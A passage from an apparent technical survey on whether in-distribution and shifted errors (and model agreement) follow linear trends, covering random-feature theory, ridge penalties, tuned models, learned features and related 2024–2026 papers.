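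The mixture formula explains this. If two classifiers have the same random part, ε₁·ε₂ equals 1 instead of nearly 0. With a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, the similarity rises from 0.25 to 1, and the classifiers agree on everything before and after the shift. Training on different subsets or in a different data order lowers the similarity somewhat, but evidently not enough.

Baek and colleagues used the same kind of classifier in 2025 to test the condition on the covariance. They evaluated the classifiers on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. On most of them, accuracy and agreement both followed tight lines, but on six the agreement trend was noticeably weaker:

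| Corruption | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fog, contrast and motion blur (each) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The theory predicts this pattern for features whose eigenvalues decay quickly. Baek and colleagues measured the covariance of the CLIP features within each class and found that the eigenvalues decayed faster under the six corruptions with weaker agreement trends. The weakest trends also occurred under the largest shifts, those with the smallest accuracy slopes. Both findings agree with the theory, but because faster decay and larger shifts occurred together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

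### Whether an agreement line guarantees an accuracy line

Using agreement as a check is safe only if agreement never follows a line when accuracy does not. Baek and colleagues address such false positives in their Theorem 5.1. For general shifts they measure how far a pair's agreement lies from the accuracy line and split this residual into three terms:

- The scale-shift term is the residual that would remain if both accuracies were exactly on their line.
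- The perturbation term comes from the distance of the two accuracies from their line.
- The covariance term comes from a change in the similarity c.

The theorem concerns the perturbation term. Suppose that the classifier farthest from the accuracy line lies below it by δ probit units, has an ID probit value z_b above 0, and belongs to a collection of mixtures that includes the optimal classifier. Then the largest perturbation term among all pairs is at least

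[Φ(h) − Φ(−h)] · δ, where h = slope × √(z⋆² − z_b²).

For example, if the slope is 0.8, the optimal classifier has 97.7% ID accuracy (z⋆ = 2) and the worst-fitting classifier has 84.1% (z_b = 1), then h is 1.39 and the factor in brackets is 0.83. If the worst-fitting classifier lies 0.3 units below the accuracy line, some pair has a perturbation term of at least 0.25. The exact formula gives 0.27 for the pair of this classifier and the optimal one.

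The bound does not cover the total residual, because the other two terms can have the opposite sign. The pair in the example has a similarity of 0.5 and an ID agreement of 84.5%, so the accuracy line predicts a shifted agreement of 79.2%. If the shift puts the weaker classifier 0.1 units below the accuracy line and also raises the similarity to 0.68, the pair's shifted agreement is exactly 79.2%, which hides the classifier's deviation from the line.

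Larger accuracy residuals are more likely to show up in the agreement rate, because two classifiers disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ. With a residual of 0.3, the shifted accuracies are 94.5% and 69.1%, so the pair can agree on at most 74.6% of the inputs, whatever their similarity. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for this pair even though the proof leaves out two of the three terms.

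The definition of the residual causes a more serious difficulty. Baek and colleagues measure it from the accuracy line, which a developer without labels does not know. The developer can only check whether the agreement points lie on some line, and they could lie on a different line from accuracy even when the residual defined in the theorem is large.

No theorem can guarantee that accuracies follow the agreement line without restricting how the labels may change. Suppose the shifted test set contains the same images as the ID test set, but new annotators define the classes differently. Each pair of models agrees as often as before, so all the agreement points lie on the diagonal. If the new definition depends on a feature that some models use more than others, the accuracies scatter. A developer who looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that the shift was harmless.

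The random-feature experiments on Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17 produced a disagreement line without a clear error line. This did not happen with the neural networks in the 2022 study on any of the eight main shifts, which is the best evidence that the check is useful in practice.

In a broader comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting shifted performance without labels, including one based on agreement lines, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods ranked results well under artificial corruptions, the kind of shift researchers had usually tested them on, but generally failed under natural shifts such as new camera locations or different groups of people.

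## 2021 to 2026: Whether the line survives regularization, small models and learned features

The exact line of Tripuraneni and colleagues requires more random features than training examples, no ridge penalty and a first layer that stays random. One equation covers the first two conditions. In general, the number x that determines the missed shares u solves

x = (1 − e)/(ω + avg[ℓu]),

where e is the fraction of the training labels that the network in effect leaves unfitted. For ridgeless networks with N > n, e is zero at every width, so x never changes. A smaller network has only N adjustable weights for n labels, which makes e equal to 1 − N/n. A ridge penalty also makes e positive, by an amount that depends on the width.

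### Fewer features than examples

Tripuraneni and colleagues plotted the errors of smaller networks for the earlier worked example, with training variances of 3 and 1/3, the hard shift and the ReLU. The relation between ID and shifted error was strongly curved. Their ridgeless formulas give these values:

| Width N/n | ID error | Error after the hard shift | Error on the wider networks' line at the same ID error |
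|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.551 |
| 0.1 | 0.799 | 1.185 | 1.261 |
| 0.25 | 0.641 | 1.190 | 1.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.616 | 1.121 | 0.997 |
| 0.8 | 1.087 | 1.714 | 1.676 |

A network without features predicts zero, so its error is 1 on both distributions. As the width grows to a quarter of n, the ID error falls by 0.36, but the shifted error rises by 0.19. The network learns the strong directions first, and these account for three quarters of the ID variance but only a tenth of the shifted variance. Its bias therefore falls by 0.73 on ID data but by only 0.36 on shifted data. The variance from the random first layer and the limited data adds 0.37 to the ID error and 0.55 to the shifted error.

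Below N = n, the width affects the bias, F₂ and the averages that multiply F₂. The variance also includes the first-layer term ψq/(1 − ψq). These parts change at different rates on the two distributions, so no single slope relates the errors. As N approaches n, the term N/(n − N) dominates and the slope approaches 1.44 again.

Tripuraneni and colleagues attribute the curvature to very small models, which predict at chance level and so have similar errors on both distributions. They point out that the image classifiers tested by Recht and colleagues also depart from a straight line at low accuracy. Their explanation accounts for the end of the curve at zero width, but not for the rise in shifted error above 1, which comes from the added variance.

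### A nonzero ridge penalty

With a ridge penalty, the deviations from a line are much smaller. Tripuraneni and colleagues measured them against a straight line through the errors at N just above n and at a very large width. For a penalty of 0.005, one of the values they plotted, their general formula gives the following errors in the same example:

| Width N/n | Unfitted fraction e | ID error | Shifted error | Straight line through the ends |
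|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.596 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 1.25 | 0.111 | 0.445 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.233 | 0.454 | 0.457 |
| Infinite | 0.036 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

In the ridgeless formula, the width appears only in t = n/(N − n), which multiplies a constant. With a penalty, the missed share in the weak directions also depends on the width, falling from 51% at N = n to 46% at infinite width. The bias, the training-set term F₁ · avg[ru(1 − u)] and the factor that multiplies t therefore all change with the width. The first-layer term from the small networks also reappears, multiplied by e. The penalty keeps the variance finite at N = n, so the part that was proportional to t no longer grows in the same way.

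The relation stays nearly straight in this example because the missed shares change by only a few percentage points. A larger penalty can change them more.

In very wide networks, the chosen penalty and the activation function affect predictions through a single number, the effective penalty. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows that these networks predict almost the same values as linear ridge regression with this effective penalty. It is the sum of a term from the nonlinearity of the features and the chosen penalty times a factor proportional to d/N. Tripuraneni and colleagues scale the penalty differently, and in their notation the effective penalty at infinite width is ω plus the chosen penalty divided by ρ.

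An infinitely wide, unpenalized network with the activation function z·exp(−z²) therefore has the same errors as a ReLU network with a penalty of 0.26. In the example, both networks have an error of 0.191 in distribution and 0.502 after the hard shift. For a given training set size and noise level, the lower ends of the lines for different activation functions all lie on one ridge-regression curve.

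### Why the best penalty can ignore the shift

Proposition 6.1 of Tripuraneni and colleagues states that, at infinite width, the same penalty is best for every equal-scale shift. Bayes' rule explains why. The true weights are independent standard normal variables, and ridge regression with a penalty constant of σ_ε² computes their mean given the training data. Predicting with these mean weights minimizes the expected squared error at every input, so the same penalty remains best when a covariate shift changes how often each input occurs.

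Patil and colleagues mention this argument for linear ridge regression and show that the result also holds for finite samples. They describe the features and labels by their means, variances and higher moments, without assuming Gaussian inputs.

For an infinitely wide network, the best effective penalty is therefore σ_ε². In the example, σ_ε² is 0.01 and ω alone is 0.363, so the best chosen penalty is negative, at −0.088. This penalty lowers the ID error from 0.073 to 0.010 and the shifted error from 0.215 to 0.026. Both lowered errors are slightly below those of ordinary least squares, which has no noisy features.

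### Tuned models share a curve

Tuning also removes most of the model's influence on the relation between the errors. With the best penalty, the infinite-width formulas reduce to

ID error = avg[κℓ/(ℓ + κ)]

shifted error = avg[κr/(ℓ + κ)],

where κ = φ/x. Patil and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for tuned linear ridge regression. The number of examples, the label noise and the activation function affect these errors only through κ, and the activation function drops out of κ as well. All tuned models of this kind therefore lie on one curve for a given shift. Training on more data moves a model down this curve. For the hard shift in the example, the curve contains these points:

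| κ | ID error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.948 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.211 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.027 |

On squared-error axes, the curve is far from straight. Its slope is 0.56 between the first two points and 2.56 between the last two. Like the trend Miller and colleagues reported, and unlike the ridgeless lines, the curve is the same for every training set size.

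### Tuning on the wrong distribution

The Bayesian argument does not apply to a finite network, because the network's random features cannot represent the ideal predictor exactly. Tripuraneni and colleagues computed the best nonnegative penalties for ReLU networks with a = 4, twice as many examples as coordinates, and a label-noise variance of 1. When they tuned the penalty on shifted data, the shifted error never rose as the network got wider.

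After tuning on ID data, the networks' shifted error still peaked under hard shifts, but their ID error did not. Over part of the range, widening a network therefore lowers its ID error but raises its shifted error, which reverses the usual trend. The peak no longer occurred at N = n, which suggests that its cause is different from that of the usual peak.

Networks with fewer features than examples needed a much larger penalty for hard shifts than for in-distribution data. For wider networks, the two penalties were similar, and at about N = 2n they were equal for every shift in the family. Tripuraneni and colleagues could not immediately explain this equality.

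The true weights in real tasks also need not resemble random draws. Patil and colleagues find that under covariate shift, the best penalty for linear ridge regression is still never negative when there are more examples than coordinates, but it can be negative if the relation between inputs and labels changes. In one of their examples, the true weights double after training, so a negative penalty helps by enlarging the fitted weights.

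They also prove that, whatever the shift, the shifted error falls as the number of examples per coordinate grows if the penalty is the best one for the shifted data. They observe this on MNIST digits with 25 to 200 training images. The theorem does not cover penalties chosen on ID data.

The shift also affects which method to choose when the aim is to protect against the worst possible weights. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) derives the lowest achievable worst-case error over the weights for high-dimensional linear regression. According to its analysis, ASGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, comes close to that error even under large shifts and strong rotations of the input directions.

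### A shorter proof for linear features

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, derive the shifted error for random features without an activation function. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a fixed linear function, and gradient descent trains the second layer. For a fully trained model, their result has the form

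shifted error = v × ID error + R.

Here R is the squared bias on the shifted data for a given first layer, and the first term is the variance from the choice of training set. This is not yet a linear trend, because both v and R change with the width. For networks that fit every training label without a ridge penalty, however, the changes combine into an exact line. A direct argument shows this when both N and d are larger than n:

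1. The n training inputs span an n-dimensional subspace. Fitting every label fixes the model's effective input weights inside this subspace, and they are the same for every first layer. Call this part θ_in.
2. Outside the subspace, the training data contains no information. The random first layer supplies weights there that average to zero and are equally likely to point in any direction. Each has an average square of ‖θ_in‖²/(N − n − 1).
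3. Averaged over first layers, the shifted error is therefore a constant plus ‖θ_in‖²/(N − n − 1) times the total shifted variance outside the subspace. The ID error has the same form, with the ID variance.

Eliminating N gives a line whose slope is the ratio of shifted to ID variance in the directions that the training inputs do not span. The argument works for any training inputs and any labels. It needs neither random true weights nor the proportional limit. For large systems, the formula of Atanasov and colleagues gives the slope as

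avg[r/(ℓ + κ)] / avg[ℓ/(ℓ + κ)], with κ chosen so that avg[ℓ/(ℓ + κ)] = n/d.

With the example's variances, the hard shift and twice as many coordinates as training examples, κ is 0.54 and the slope is 2.13. ReLU networks, whose features are noisier, have a slope of 1.37 under the same conditions.

Atanasov and colleagues also cover models whose training stops early. These models leave some labels unfitted, so the missed shares depend on the width and the line bends, as with a ridge penalty.

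### Averaging networks and changing the target

*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), the study by Hao and colleagues that Laguerre mentions, finds that wider ridgeless ReLU random-feature models have lower loss under a shift. Its theory also suggests why averaging several models helps under a shift. The results are upper and lower bounds on the in-distribution and shifted errors, and these bounds are compatible with a linear trend but do not imply one.

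In the exact formulas for ridgeless networks with N > n, averaging the predictions of K networks with the same training data but different first layers divides t by K, so the average lies on the same line as a wider network. For example, averaging four networks that each have twice as many features as training examples gives the same errors as one network with five times as many features as examples.

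*Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) studies kernel ridge regression, the infinite-width counterpart of random-feature regression. It proves that restricting the method to a random subspace, which saves time and memory, need not reduce accuracy under covariate shift. The guarantees are upper bounds on the error, and it is unknown whether the errors of different subspaces fall on a line.

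Laguerre gives an exact asymptotic error for a change in the target. The inputs keep their distribution, but the true weights are multiplied by a factor w after training. For the unit-scale data of the example,

shifted error = ID error + (1 − w)² − 2(1 − w) · avg[ℓu].

For ridgeless networks with N > n, the last two terms do not depend on the width, so the slope is exactly 1. If the true weights halve, the error of every such network in the example rises by 0.077. With a ridge penalty, avg[ℓu] falls as the network widens, and the increase in error grows. With a penalty of 0.005, the increase is 0.047 at N = n and 0.071 at infinite width.

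Laguerre proves that a weaker signal after training raises error more in wider networks, and contrasts this with covariate shift, where width helps. The example shows that this effect comes from the regularization penalty. The effect is small compared with the fall in ID error, so the wider network still has the lower shifted error.

### When the first layer learns

Tripuraneni and colleagues left networks with learned features to future work. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) describes earlier work showing that, for isotropic input data and a target that depends on one direction, a single gradient step aligns the first layer with that direction. The network can then do much better than random features on test data from the training distribution. This comparison does not measure error under distribution shift.

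*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) describes such an update as a distribution shift of the original kernel, the function that measures how similar the network's features are for two inputs. This suggests a simple way to extend the argument for linear features. If training stretches the first-layer weights along some input directions, by the same factors at every width, the network behaves like an untrained one whose inputs have been stretched by those factors. The proof then applies to the stretched inputs.

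Varying the width still gives an exact line, but its slope depends on what the first layer has learned. In the case with twice as many coordinates as examples, the slope is 2.13 for a random first layer. It falls to 1.91 if learning shrinks the weights in the weak directions to a third of their size. If learning instead rescales the weights so that the stretched inputs vary equally in every direction, the slope rises to 2.73.

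If the stretching depends on the width, the networks no longer share the same average prediction and the proof fails. Real training could easily make the stretching depend on the width, since the update to the first layer depends on the network's random starting weights and on how long training lasts. It is unknown whether the errors of gradient-trained two-layer networks still follow a line under covariate shift.

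In a related model, learned structure can make a network fragile. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyzes networks that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. If every training problem has the same input covariance, the network can store a transformation that equalizes the variances. Rotating the covariance at test time makes this transformation wrong, and the shifted loss rises with the rotation angle at every depth. Training on randomly rotated covariances prevents the network from storing such a transformation. The relationship between ID and shifted loss across networks of different depths remains unknown.
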